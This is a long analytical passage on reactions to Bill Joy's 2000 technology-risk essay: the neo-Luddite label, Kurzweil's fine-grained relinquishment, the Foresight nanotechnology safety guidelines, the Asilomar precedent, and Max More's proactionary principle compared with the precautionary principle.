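Joy made it easy to accuse him of neo-Luddism by quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", at length near the start of the essay. He printed the passage about dependence on machines first and named Kaczynski afterwards. Kurzweil had done the same in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, where readers had to turn the page to learn who wrote the passage. Joy had tried this on his friends by handing them the book and watching their reactions.

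Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy had felt that he might be the next target. He called Kaczynski's actions murderous and "criminally insane", and added that Kaczynski was clearly a Luddite, "but simply saying this does not dismiss his argument".

Many readers remembered the quotation better than the disclaimer. By 17 March 2000, less than a week after the essay appeared, The Register noted that sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals, had "pounced" on it, although Joy's main concern lay elsewhere. Kilty (2000), in *Bill Joy's Fears*, wrongly wrote that Joy described his own concerns as "New Luddite" thinking. "The New Luddite Challenge" is the heading over the passage Joy quoted, and he later said plainly in the essay that he was no Luddite. Sawyer (2015), in *Bill Joy, 15 years on*,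 still called the essay an "antitechnology manifesto".

The quotation was also a poor choice because Joy hardly needed it. His case about plagues and replicators does not depend on anything Kaczynski wrote, and Moravec supplied a scenario in which robots displace humans. Kaczynski was more useful to Joy as an example than as an authority. After recalling the novel about a biologist who releases a plague, Joy remarked that people were lucky Kaczynski had been a mathematician, because he feared what a single intelligent, murderous person could do with the right knowledge.

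### "I am not a Luddite"

Joy rejected the name "Luddite", citing his career in computing and his belief that the search for scientific truth is valuable, that great engineering brings material progress, and that the Industrial Revolution had "immeasurably improved everyone's life". A newspaper headline had recently promised golden rice "unless the Luddites win", and Joy denied that the term applied to his friends Amory and Hunter Lovins, who had written about the dangers of genetically engineered crops.

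Joy's technical career proves little about whether he was a neo-Luddite. The original Luddites were expert machine operators, and Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, asked for "a moratorium on progress" and said that if such thoughts were Luddite, then he was a Luddite too. Joy's opinion of the Industrial Revolution is much better evidence, because Kaczynski's manifesto opens by calling that revolution a disaster for the human race.

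Joy was not the first critic of technology to feel he had to deny being a Luddite. MIT Technology Review's *Look Out for the Luddite Label* (1997) had noted how often people say "I'm no Luddite, but…" before even the mildest criticism of a technology, and warned that the label shuts thoughtful sceptics out of policy debates. Joy rejected the label for himself and his friends but was willing to apply it to Kaczynski.

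### Joy compared with four other critics

Two books published soon after Joy's essay also called for limits on new technology. Bill McKibben, an environmental writer whom Sale had listed in the 1990s among the critics of technology, published *Enough* in 2003. He accepted gene therapy for sick people but opposed heritable genetic changes that parents would choose for their children. He feared that such children could never be sure their achievements were their own. He extended the argument to the more ambitious plans for robotics and nanotechnology.

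The political scientist Francis Fukuyama worried in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that genetic enhancement might alter the shared human nature on which he thought equal rights rest. He wanted governments to ban reproductive cloning and to set up regulators able to distinguish treatment from enhancement. Joy had touched on the same fear when he wrote that people might re-engineer themselves into "several separate and unequal species".

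| | What should people give up? | Why? | By what means? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | The most dangerous GNR technologies and the knowledge that leads to them | Risk of extinction | Treaties, inspections and a scientists' oath |
| Kaczynski | The industrial system as a whole | Loss of freedom and dignity | Revolution, and in his own case murder |
| Sale | Industrial technologies that damage communities and nature | Harm to work, community and the living world | Protest and local democratic choice |
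| McKibben | Inheritable genetic changes to humans, and the most ambitious robotics and nanotechnology | Loss of meaning in human life | Persuasion and democratic laws |
| Fukuyama | Reproductive cloning and some genetic enhancement | Threat to human nature and equal rights | Regulators with legal powers |

Joy is closest to Fukuyama in the means he proposed and has least in common with Kaczynski. His reasons differ from those of all four, because his main fear was that the technologies would escape control or fall into the wrong hands. McKibben and Fukuyama feared them even if they worked as intended. If engineers could guarantee that no replicator would escape and no terrorist would make a plague, most of Joy's case would disappear, although his worries about robots and immortality would remain. McKibben would object to engineered children just as strongly, and Sale would probably say that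 the guarantee required still more centralised control.

Joy's remedy also conflicted with Sale's. Joy's inspectors would need international agreements, technical staff and the power to enter laboratories around the world. Sale wanted to break up large institutions of that kind, and Kaczynski, who regarded modern technology as a single system, wanted to bring all of it down.

"Neo-Luddite" is mostly wrong as a description of Joy. He wanted to keep computers, industry and most medicine, and he admired the history that neo-Luddites deplored. The label has some basis in his remarks about growth and in his approval of Thoreau's complaint that "we do not ride on the railroad; it rides upon us". It would fit somewhat better if he had meant to give up all of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, as More supposed, but even that is far less than Glendinning's list. Joy is more like the Nottinghamshire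 knitters, who also objected to some machines and not others. But Joy was predicting a harm, whereas the knitters were defending their wages against one they could already see.

Calling Joy a neo-Luddite also doesn't answer his argument, because his feelings about machines don't affect whether a small group could build a plague. Gilder and Vigilante did make a relevant argument when they questioned whether the threats he described were feasible. If they were right, relinquishment would be unnecessary regardless of Joy's attitude to technology.

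### The label since 2001

In December 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, announced ten nominees for its annual Luddite Award. ITIF (2015) described neo-Luddites as people who want a world "largely free of risk, innovation, or uncontrolled change". The nominees included campaigners for a ban on "killer robots", states that limited automatic licence-plate readers, and a paper industry that opposed electronic labelling. But people can oppose surveillance or protect paper sales without wanting such a world.

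"Alarmists" who warned of an AI apocalypse won ITIF's Luddite Award with 27 percent of the public vote. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, named Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking but conceded that neither was personally a Luddite. He said it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much in advancing AI research as Musk (ITIF, 2016). But he objected that their warnings encouraged neo-Luddism in others and might frighten away funding. This objection doesn't address whether the warnings are true. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards* called the exercise "dumb" and recalled that the previous year's main winners were state governments that had stopped Tesla, the car maker Musk runs, from selling directly to customers.

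Gavin Mueller's *Breaking Things at Work* (2021) and Brian Merchant's *Blood in the Machine* (2023) reclaim the name Luddite. They defend the original Luddites as workers who resisted employers' use of machines against them, and apply the lesson to present-day jobs. This account is closer to Binfield's history than Sale's was, and further from Joy's position. Merchant has been suspicious of talk about an AI apocalypse, and argued in a 2023 newspaper column that it helps AI companies sell their products. A person can therefore be a Luddite in this sense without having any interest in relinquishment.

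Opponents of an AI pause still call its supporters Luddites. In October 2025 The Washington Post reported on recordings of private lectures in which the investor Peter Thiel described the Antichrist of this century as a Luddite who wants to stop all science. He gave as examples the climate activist Greta Thunberg and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants an international ban on building superintelligent machines. Yudkowsky took part in the extropians' online discussions in the 1990s and favours using biotechnology to make people more intelligent, something McKibben wanted to prevent.

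## What did Kurzweil and the Foresight guidelines propose instead?

Theodore Kaczynski wanted people to give up industrial technology altogether. In his October 2000 reply to Joy, Kurzweil treated this as the most sweeping of three levels of relinquishment:

- Giving up all technology, which he thought neither desirable nor feasible.
- Giving up a whole field, such as nanotechnology, which he called "untenable".
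- Giving up specified dangerous capabilities while work in the field continues. He called this "fine-grained" relinquishment and wanted technologists to make it part of their professional ethics.

Kurzweil said that he and Joy both wanted technology to progress and both worried about its dangers. If they disagreed, he said, it was about "the granularity of relinquishment that is both feasible and desirable". But the difference was more than one of degree, because Joy wanted to limit the pursuit of some knowledge, while Kurzweil's examples limit only what people build. If knowledge alone is enough for mass destruction, as Joy feared, a rule about machines will not remove the danger.

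Both of Kurzweil's examples come from nanotechnology. Developers would build neither machines that can replicate in a natural environment nor replicators that carry their own instructions for replication. He gave no example from genetics, although he told a congressional committee in April 2003 that self-replicating biotechnology was the most immediate danger. He also wanted regulators, defensive technologies and computer-assisted police surveillance, which he admitted would be hard to reconcile with privacy.

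### Can people give up only the dangerous parts?

Kurzweil agreed with Kaczynski that the benefits and risks of technology are deeply entangled, but they disagreed about which are greater. Kaczynski gave the example of medicine, which depends on progress in chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, and on expensive equipment that only a rich industrial society can supply. If he was right that nobody can keep the good parts of technology without the bad, fine-grained relinquishment is impossible.

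The example supports a weaker conclusion than the one Kaczynski drew. Medicine depends on chemistry, but not on everything chemists can make, such as nerve gas. Good and bad technologies may share their science and tools, but Kurzweil's proposal requires only that the products be separate. Giving up a capability on his list would work only if people can recognise it, useful work is possible without it, and no one can easily develop it from permitted work.

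Useful work probably doesn't require replicators that live in nature. Ralph Merkle said that they look "like a fine thing to relinquish", a remark quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the book he wrote with fellow nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas. He and Freitas point out that even a medical device that works inside the body need not copy itself there. A factory can make it, and it can be smaller and simpler if it does not have to replicate.

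In *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*, Kurzweil (2006) later proposed two exceptions, one for probes sent to explore other planetary systems and one for a planetary immune system of tiny machines that would destroy hostile replicators. Freitas thought these defenders would not need to replicate, because surveillance and factories placed in advance could supply enough of them. Kurzweil agreed that this would work at first, but expected that the defenders would eventually have to copy themselves on the spot.

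An attack that Kurzweil imagined in the same essay shows why speed might matter. Hostile replicators would spread around the world for several weeks while using only one in every 10¹⁵ carbon atoms in living things, then multiply where they were. About 50 doublings would be enough to consume the rest, because 2⁵⁰ is about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. At 100 seconds per doubling, that would take less than an hour and a half. Defenders from a distant factory might arrive too late, although surveillance would have had several weeks to find the replicators first. Defence would require the capability that Kurzweil most wanted people to give up if he was right, but not if Freitas was.

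An engineer who can build a replicator that depends on outside help already knows much of what it takes to build one that does not, so the short step from one to the other is hard to avoid. The Foresight Institute's guidelines proposed design measures to make that step harder.

### The design rules of June 2000

Participants in the February 1999 Monterey workshop were still debating whether their draft was ready for wide publication when Joy's essay appeared. The first public version came out on 14 June 2000, according to Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000).

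Version 3.7 of the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines* contains general principles and specific design rules. Its central requirement is that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". This prohibits gray goo, and the other rules cover how to prevent it.

| Rule | Failure it is meant to prevent | Does it stop accidents? | Does it stop misuse? |
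|---|---|---|---|
| No replication in nature | An escaped replicator lives off its surroundings | Yes, if developers comply | No |
| Artificial "vitamin" | An escaped replicator finds everything it needs | Yes | Only until someone supplies the vitamin or redesigns the machine |
| Broadcast architecture | A replicator keeps copying itself outside its operators' control | Yes | Only until someone builds a transmitter or adds memory |
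| Blueprint that errors scramble | Replicators evolve through copying errors | Yes | No |
| Audit trails | Nobody can trace a replicator to its source | No, but they help to find the cause | They deter people who fear being caught |
| Expiry dates | A lost replicator works indefinitely | Yes, if copies inherit the date | Only until someone removes the date |

The "vitamin" is a substance that the replicator needs but cannot make or find in nature, so its supply limits the number of copies. A replicator that escaped with enough vitamin for a thousand copies would double about ten times and stop. At Eric Drexler's rate of 1,000 seconds per doubling, this would take less than three hours. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a similar method in gut bacteria, in which biologists removed the gene for making thymidine, a building block of DNA. The bacteria can live in the gut, where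 thymidine is available, but die within 72 hours outside it. A vitamin that did not occur in nature would confine them more tightly.

Broadcast architecture keeps the instructions outside the replicator. Drexler's 1986 assembler carried a complete set of plans, as did the self-replicating machines proposed earlier by the mathematician John von Neumann. In a broadcast design, a central computer keeps the plans and sends instructions to many simple constructors, for example as pulses of pressure. Each constructor carries out instructions as they arrive and does not store the plan. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* lists three advantages. The part that has to replicate is smaller and simpler, operators can quickly switch it to making something new, and it cannot function by itself, so a constructor that drifts out of range stops copying.

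Kurzweil thought broadcast architecture could make nanotechnology safer than biotechnology, because it is "impossible in the biological world". Freitas and Merkle, however, give the living cell as an example of it. The nucleus sends out messenger molecules, which up to ten million ribosomes use as instructions for making proteins. Both claims are defensible. Freitas and Merkle are right that the ribosomes carry no plans, but the nucleus is inside the cell, and when the cell divides, both new cells get the DNA. Cells therefore lack the safety feature of a broadcast design, which is that the plans stay outside whatever replicates.

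Kurzweil also explained to Congress how someone could defeat the design. A modified constructor could save the instructions and pass them on to its copies. Designers could prevent this by giving constructors too little memory to hold all the instructions, but someone misusing the technology could add more.

The guidelines were less strict than Kurzweil's second example. They recommend dependence on broadcasts as one of several possible safety mechanisms, and they allow a replicator to carry its own blueprint if the blueprint is encrypted so that any copying error turns it into nonsense. In living things, a mutation often changes a small part of the plan, so the offspring may survive and occasionally does better than its parent. With this kind of encryption, one wrong bit scrambles the whole decoded plan. Suppose that a blueprint is only 1,000 bits long, and that as many as 2⁵⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰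 possible plans would produce a working replicator. The chance that a scrambled plan is one of them is

2⁵⁰⁰ / 2¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁵⁰⁰

or about one in 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. Evolution would have almost nothing to work with.

But scrambling does not hinder someone who copies the blueprint perfectly, so the guidelines also recommend encrypting instructions to discourage piracy and irresponsible proliferation. Freeman Dyson, quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, found this use of encryption the most interesting idea in the document, and wondered whether cells had evolved something like it to keep viruses from hijacking them. Kurzweil was less impressed and compared it to the copy protection on music files, which people had easily defeated. Once one person removes the protection, everybody can copy the contents.

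An expiry date works only if every copy of a replicator inherits the original date. If each copy received a fresh one-day limit, a population that doubles every 1,000 seconds could double 86 times before the first machine expired, and it would never die out. Reynolds (2003), in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy*, suggested limiting the number of generations. A limit of 20 doublings would cap the descendants of one machine at 2²⁰, or about a million.

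### Accidents and attacks

Several safeguards together can make an accident very unlikely. If four of them fail independently, each in one case out of a thousand, the chance that all four fail together is

(10⁻³)⁴ = 10⁻¹²

or one in a trillion. The real risk would be higher if a single design error could disable several of them at once.

An attacker can deliberately remove the safeguards one by one. If each takes six months to remove, removing all four takes two years. Each extra layer would then add only six months to the attacker's work, even though it multiplies the odds against an accident.

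Kurzweil told Congress that the guidelines were likely to prevent accidental releases, but that a determined opponent could get past each layer. Reynolds, a law professor who had attended the Monterey workshop, thought the real problem was "not accident, but abuse". A two-year delay would still be valuable if defenders used it well. Kurzweil wrote in 2006 that he wanted defensive technology to stay one or more steps ahead of destructive technology, "or at least no more than a quick step behind". In the attack described in his own essay, defenders would have less than 90 minutes to respond once the second stage began.

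### Joy's insurance proposal

In May 2000, Joy suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. Insurers would charge more for risky designs than for safe ones. Joy made the suggestion at a session led by Neil Jacobstein, chairman of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, which was Foresight's partner in the Monterey workshop.

Version 3.7 of the Foresight guidelines only suggests insurance discounts for organisations that certify that they follow the guidelines. A discount benefits developers who already plan to buy insurance but does not penalise those who buy none. The document lists insurance requirements among the possible ways to enforce future versions.

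Even mandatory insurance would mainly reduce accidents at companies with money to lose, since terrorists would not buy it. Insurers would also have no past losses from which to calculate a premium, so any figure they chose in 2000 for a runaway assembler would have been a guess.

Jacobstein's history of the guidelines lists people who commented on version 5 or on the risks it addressed, including Joy, Kurzweil and a "Max Moore", presumably Max More. The three men had disagreed sharply in 2000, but by 2005 they all seem to have helped with the same document.

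### Manufacturing without replicators

The guidelines changed most in 2004, after Drexler and Chris Phoenix published a paper on "safe exponential manufacturing". They argued that molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating assemblers, which would be inefficient and needlessly complicated. A factory could instead contain many small machines, each doing one job like a robot on an assembly line, that joined tiny parts into larger ones until the product was finished. A machine removed from the factory would be as inert as "a light bulb pulled from its socket".

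Version 4 of the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines* adopted this approach. Version 3.7 had recommended that developers make replicators safe, but version 4 recommends that they design manufacturing systems without replicators and avoid them elsewhere too, "except in approved and controlled circumstances". It does not specify who would give the approval.

Jacobstein also turned the rules into three scorecards, for professionals, industry and governments. Users score themselves from 0 to 5 on each item, for maximum totals of 40, 40 and 55 points. The totals hide how users scored on the most important items. A company that scored zero on making replicators unable to live in nature, and five on everything else, would still get 35 out of 40. The government scorecard makes access for outside inspectors a condition of using advanced nanotechnology, which is close to what Joy had proposed.

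*Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006, draft version 6) defined an autonomous replicator as a device that contains both the machinery and the instructions to build devices like itself. Jacobstein wrote that manufacturing did not require such a device "either in development or in application". Chemists and nanotechnologists were still arguing over whether assemblers were possible.

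This is the best answer anyone in the dispute gave to the entanglement problem. If factories can supply cheap goods and medical devices without autonomous replicators, people can give up those replicators and lose very little. Kurzweil (2006) accepted that manufacturing did not need self-replication, but warned that it would still be "hidden within the system". That is plausible, because a factory able to make almost anything could presumably make the parts of another factory. But if people had to order and assemble the parts and supply the new factory with materials, factories could not spread by accident as bacteria do.

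Version 6 also discusses misuse more openly. It warns that a sophisticated group of terrorists might, "with considerable difficulty", build replicators that could spread in nature, and that a determined adversary can get around most guidelines and built-in controls. To counter these threats, it recommends monitoring and an immune system, much as Kurzweil had.

The entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt complained in 2006 that the guidelines treated self-replication as unnecessary and unlikely, yet nearly half their rules dealt with it. She proposed a treaty that would give one international organisation the exclusive right to produce replicators. This would create the kind of monopoly that made Vernor Vinge suspicious of relinquishment. In a 2009 talk, *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing*, Lewis agreed that the guidelines had the wrong emphasis. Lewis considered accidental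 gray goo a distraction, and worried more about governments using surveillance to suppress dissent and about how people would earn a living.

### The example of Asilomar

Foresight modelled its guidelines on the American rules for recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The rules grew out of the moratorium that Dyson praised. Paul Berg had begun research with a tumour virus and *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and some scientists feared that such work might create an infectious form of cancer. Berg agreed to postpone the experiment and in 1974 joined the call for a wider halt. A three-day meeting at Asilomar, California, ended the halt in February 1975.

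The participants specified two kinds of containment. Physical containment meant specially equipped laboratories and trained staff. Biological containment meant using bacteria too delicate to survive outside the laboratory, and carriers of DNA that could multiply only in certain hosts. Foresight's "vitamin" applies biological containment to machines. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on the participants' work.

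Asilomar is the best precedent for fine-grained relinquishment. Biologists gave up particular experiments, most of them temporarily, and biotechnology grew into a large industry. Reynolds called the system they created the most successful example of technology control in the twentieth century. Companies that took no NIH money did not have to follow the guidelines, but many submitted their research for review anyway, and standard licensing agreements called for compliance. Kurzweil also approved, writing in 2006 that well-defined temporary moratoriums like the one in 1975 might occasionally be necessary, though probably not in nanotechnology.

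The precedent is weaker as a test of safety rules, because the experiments may never have been very dangerous. The NIH relaxed its rules as experience accumulated, and by 2009 Lewis had concluded that the scientists who had seen no significant risk were right.

The organisers also chose to leave out deliberate misuse. They discussed how to keep research from accidentally harming the public, but not whether the technology would make biological weapons deadlier. Lewis thought this narrow focus was why they succeeded, but it also makes Asilomar a poor guide to the danger Joy feared most. The Soviet Union was expanding its secret biological weapons programme in the same years, and Kurzweil himself pointed out that a bioterrorist would not have to follow the Asilomar guidelines.

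The biologists also had a strong incentive to agree. They already had the technology and wanted to use it. Agreeing on rules let them resume their experiments and helped persuade Congress that further restrictions were unnecessary. Nanotechnologists had no such incentive, because they had no assemblers. As Lewis observed, none of the work they needed to do in the next decade or so depended on having rules for runaway replicators.

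### Who adopted the guidelines?

The first company to support the Foresight guidelines was Zyvex, in June 2000. Zyvex employed both Merkle and Freitas, who had helped to write them, so its support is weak evidence of wider acceptance. Its chief executive, Jim Von Ehr, wanted agencies, even military ones, to require a pledge of adherence before funding advanced nanotechnology research. This would have given the guidelines the same force for researchers as the NIH rules. But Jacobstein named no organisation that had adopted them in his history, written six years later. He acknowledged that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation had "made acceptance difficult".

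Kurzweil and Christine Peterson, the president of Foresight, testified before Congress in April 2003 and then advised on amendments to a nanotechnology bill. The version the House passed in May called for a study of safe nanotechnology, covering self-replicating machines, their release into nature, encryption and defensive technologies. The final law called only for a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was a technically feasible way to manufacture materials and devices. Reynolds complained that researchers had already demonstrated self-assembly, so a narrow study would accomplish little.

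Voluntary rules can still affect people who ignore them if those people need something from those who comply. The Foresight guidelines would give violators less access to intellectual property, technology and markets, and would restrict the means of developing molecular manufacturing to those who had agreed to the rules. Reynolds also expected researchers who believed in the rules to notice misconduct that officials would miss. He preferred voluntary rules to strict regulation, which can be self-defeating. His example was the American workplace safety agency, whose rules were so demanding that it had controlled only ten of the many toxic substances in workplaces.

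These pressures would work on a company that needs customers and partners, but would do little against a government with its own laboratories or a group that had stolen a design. Reynolds discussed licensing people who work with the riskiest kinds of nanotechnology, as governments do with explosives, but noted that bombers get around those controls by mixing fuel oil with fertiliser.

Freitas and Merkle went further than the guidelines, calling for national and international legal bans on any replicator that could evolve or that competed with living things for resources. Such a ban would need verification, and by Joy's own rule, verification gets harder as the forbidden activity comes to resemble legitimate work. A constructor with enough extra memory to store its instructions could look almost exactly like a legal one. Under a ban on the whole field, inspectors who found any assembler would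 know that someone had broken the rules.

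## What does the proactionary principle say?

Freitas and Merkle wanted the law to forbid certain replicators before anyone had built one. Environmental policy already had a general rule for restricting activities before harm is proven, called the precautionary principle. Max More thought this rule, taken literally, would stop almost all progress, and wrote the proactionary principle to replace it.

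### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

*Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002) traces that principle back at least to German environmental law of the 1970s. It has no universally accepted wording, and its versions differ greatly in what they require.

The best-known weak form of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not put off cost-effective measures merely because the science is not fully certain. A government that suspects a pesticide of poisoning rivers cannot answer that the proof is incomplete, but it can still answer that the damage would be minor or that the proposed measure costs too much. Sandin and colleagues call this an "argumentative" version because it rules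 out one argument for delay without requiring anyone to act.

The strong form of the precautionary principle comes from a meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Raffensperger, Tickner and colleagues (1998) printed the resulting statement in *The Precautionary Principle*. Under it, people should take precautions when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. It does not require the harm to be serious or the precautions to be cost-effective. The proponent of the activity also bears the burden of proof.

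### More's six objections

More made the same six objections in the first two numbered versions of his principle:

1. The precautionary principle assumes the worst about a technology, but assumes that doing without it will cause no disaster.
2. It distracts people from established dangers, especially natural ones.
3. It treats restrictions as harmless, although they can make people poorer and therefore less healthy.
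4. It ignores the benefits of technology and favours nature over humanity.
5. It unfairly makes innovators prove that they are innocent.
6. It conflicts with common law, which makes people pay for the injuries they cause, in proportion to the risk they could have foreseen.

The complaint about the burden of proof applies only to the Wingspread form, because the Rio form, Principle 15, does not assign the burden to anyone. The complaint about costly restrictions also mostly does not apply to the Rio form, which covers only cost-effective measures. But that limit is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because "cost-effective" often means the cheapest way to reach a goal, and a ban may be the cheapest way to reach zero risk. As for common law, Principle 13 of the same United Nations declaration asks states to make laws on liability and compensation for victims of pollution.

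The objections about distraction and lost benefits apply to both forms. Governments have limited money and attention under either one, and Principle 15 doesn't require them to consider how a technology would have helped people.

Defenders of the precautionary principle have the best answer to the charge about worst cases. Sandin and colleagues imagine a food colouring, "R&D Orange No. 17", with a 1 in 10¹⁹ chance of giving a person cancer over a lifetime. If all eight billion people on Earth ate it, the expected number of cancers would be less than one billionth. Critics say that the principle would ban it anyway. The defenders reply that acting without full certainty is different from acting without evidence, and that they found no authoritative version of the principle that requires acting without evidence. People can also set a threshold below which they ignore a risk. Hopster, a philosopher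 at the University of Twente, argues that an imagined catastrophe must reach a minimum level of plausibility before it justifies precautions.

Some philosophers do base precaution on the worst case. They use a rule called maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* shows how this can go wrong. One option pays 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and another pays 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because 6 is more than 5. But if the better circumstances have a 99 percent chance, the first option is worth 6.99 on average and the second 14.9. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases where:

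- people have no reliable probabilities
- they care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum
- the rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes
- the threats are realistic.

More's third objection is harder to answer. Banning a pesticide might prevent poisoning but cause crops to fail and people to starve. Sandin and colleagues reply that any decision rule leads to bad decisions if people ignore the famine, and that the precautionary principle should apply to precautions too. This reply concedes much of what More wanted. It also creates a problem for the Wingspread form. If the pesticide and the ban both threaten health, the farmer and the regulator both bear the burden of proof, and the principle does not settle whether to ban the pesticide.

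From the first version on, More also argued that progress would have stopped if people had widely applied the precautionary principle in the past, leaving the world without chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays. In 2013 he added aeroplanes, aspirin and penicillin, which is toxic to guinea pigs. Raffensperger and colleagues cite the history of smoking. Doctors strongly suspected that it caused lung cancer long before anyone proved it, and many smokers died in the meantime. They also point out that American law already makes drug manufacturers show that a new drug is safe and effective. Patients still get new drugs, so putting the burden of proof on the producer does not in practice stop all progress, though it may delay some of it.

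More quoted the Wingspread statement without its last two sentences, which require an open, democratic process that includes the people affected and considers all the alternatives, "including no action". Version 1.2 of his own principle contains very similar requirements and also uses the words "including no action". But the Wingspread group presumably meant giving up the activity, while More seems to have meant leaving it unrestricted. In a lecture on nanotechnology in July 2005, published as More (2006), he advised his audience not to assume that they had to do something.

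The European Commission's version of the precautionary principle was also closer to More's ideas than he suggests in his criticism. The Commission's guidelines of February 2000, summarised in CORDIS's *Communication on precautionary principle now adopted*, already required proportionate measures, an examination of the costs and benefits of both action and inaction, and review as new data came in. More's principle includes all three requirements.

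### From seven factors to five "Pro-Actions"

The Extropy Institute's Vital Progress Summit of February 2004, chaired by Natasha Vita-More, targeted both the precautionary principle and *Beyond Therapy*, a report by President George W. Bush's bioethics council, which the Extropy Institute (2004) called "ultraconservative". The day before the discussion began, the organisers announced a "ProActionary Statement" that had not yet been written.

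The keynote participants did not all oppose restrictions. Freitas wanted some replicators banned, and Kurzweil called technology a "double-edged sword" in his *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit* (Kurzweil, 2004).

Version 1.0, a draft for public comment, had seven factors. Version 1.2, dated 29 July 2005, refers to nine components but lists ten. The most likely explanation is that More miscounted after keeping the original seven and adding three.

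| Component in version 1.2 | What it requires | Other versions |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to innovate | Those who propose a restriction bear the burden of proof | In all versions, but in the preamble in 2013 |
| Objectivity | Use science, explicit forecasts, disinterested experts and a devil's advocate | Version 1.0 asked only for science and an allowance for biases |
| Comprehensiveness | Compare all reasonable options, and count lost opportunities and indirect effects | Version 1.0 had the lost opportunities but not the full comparison |
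| Openness | Consider everyone affected and let them contribute | New in version 1.2 |
| Simplicity | Use methods no more complex than necessary | New in version 1.2, dropped in 2013 |
| Triage | Deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones | Merged with prioritisation in November 2005 |
| Symmetrical treatment | Judge natural and technological risks by the same standard | In all versions |
| Proportionality | Restrict only if harm is both severe and significantly probable, and no more than the harm warrants | In all versions, with restitution added in 2013 |
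| Prioritisation | Put people before other species, health before the environment, and immediate, more certain or irreversible harms before others | The 2013 chapter drops the rankings of people over other species and health over the environment |
| Renew and refresh | Set a trigger for reconsidering the decision | New in version 1.2 |

More also softened the opening summary. Version 1.0 set conditions for restrictive measures and ended with a call to "protect" the freedom to innovate. Version 1.2 also gave responsibilities to people who develop and deploy technologies, and it replaced the call to "protect" that freedom with a call to give it "a high priority".

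In November 2005 More posted an "almost-final version" to the extropians' mailing list and asked for comments. He had merged triage with prioritisation and added "Respect Tradeoffs", so there were still ten components. In the new component, he wrote that people value things differently and that decision makers should let them choose for themselves where feasible.

For *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013), More reduced the list to five "Pro-Actions": be objective and comprehensive, prioritise natural and human risks, embrace diverse input, make response and restitution proportionate, and revisit and revise. Under the chapter's version, whoever is responsible for harm must make restitution quickly, and any restriction should be as narrow as possible while still working. More took a harder tone elsewhere, writing that prohibition "rarely works" and that greater uncertainty makes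 major policy changes harder to justify. For a poorly understood technology, this is nearly the opposite of the Wingspread rule.

### Applying the components to a halt on nanotechnology

In his 2005 lecture, More quoted Joy's demand, called it "precautionary relinquishment" and described the enforcement it would need as "terrifying". His principle offers a more orderly way to test the proposal. Suppose that in 2000 a government was considering a halt to all research on molecular nanotechnology. Joy's critics understood him to be asking for this, though his essay did not clearly go that far.

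Under the principle of freedom to innovate, research continues unless Joy can make his case, and he offered no probability for a gray goo accident. Under the principle of objectivity, the evidence he did have counts for less. He expected assemblers within about 20 years after a physicist told him about progress in molecular electronics, which is far from the structured forecast More wanted. But More's own hopes for ending ageing would meet that standard little better. Disinterested experts would also have been hard to find, because the people who knew most about assemblers in 2000 were often promoting them.

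Science also can't determine how much evidence is enough. As Sandin and colleagues explain, scientists usually worry most about believing in an effect that does not exist, while a regulator may do more damage by believing that a poison is harmless.

Comprehensiveness counts heavily against the halt. The government would have to count the medical and environmental benefits that a halt might lose, and compare the halt with narrower measures. The Foresight guidelines of June 2000 were one such measure. More suggested others in his lecture, including industry standards, published scorecards and pressure from ethical investment funds. If a narrow rule removed most of the danger with a fraction of the losses, the halt would be the worse option by this test, even if Joy was right about the danger.

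Openness and simplicity hardly affect the result. Consulting everyone with an interest does not produce an answer, because everyone has an interest in surviving and every patient has an interest in new medicine. A simple method of deciding could favour either side.

Triage favours continuing, because cancer was killing people in 2000 and assemblers did not exist. Even after 2006, *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* in The New Atlantis described nanomachine research as the work of a tiny group using computer models, without federal research money. But cures made by assemblers were as hypothetical as gray goo, so triage supports medical research in general more clearly than it supports nanotechnology. Because the field was so small, a halt would also have interrupted very little work at first.

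The principle's rule of symmetrical treatment, which judges technological risks by the same standards as natural ones, does not settle whether to relinquish a dangerous technology. Under this rule, a government should not fear a replicator more than an equally dangerous germ just because people made the replicator, but it should act against the replicator if it would act against the germ.

Proportionality matters most in this case. Gray goo would certainly be severe, and the government could not discount the harm by assuming that people would adapt, because they could not. But Joy had not shown that it was significantly probable, and stopping a whole field is a large response to a danger from one kind of machine. More never said what probability counts as "significant", although the outcome depends heavily on it. The philosopher David Resnik's version of the precautionary principle, as described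 by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires "reasonable measures" against serious threats that are plausible. Scientific arguments such as analogy can make a threat plausible even if nobody thinks it likely. Bacteria already copy themselves, so gray goo might be plausible enough to meet Resnik's condition without having the significant probability that More requires.

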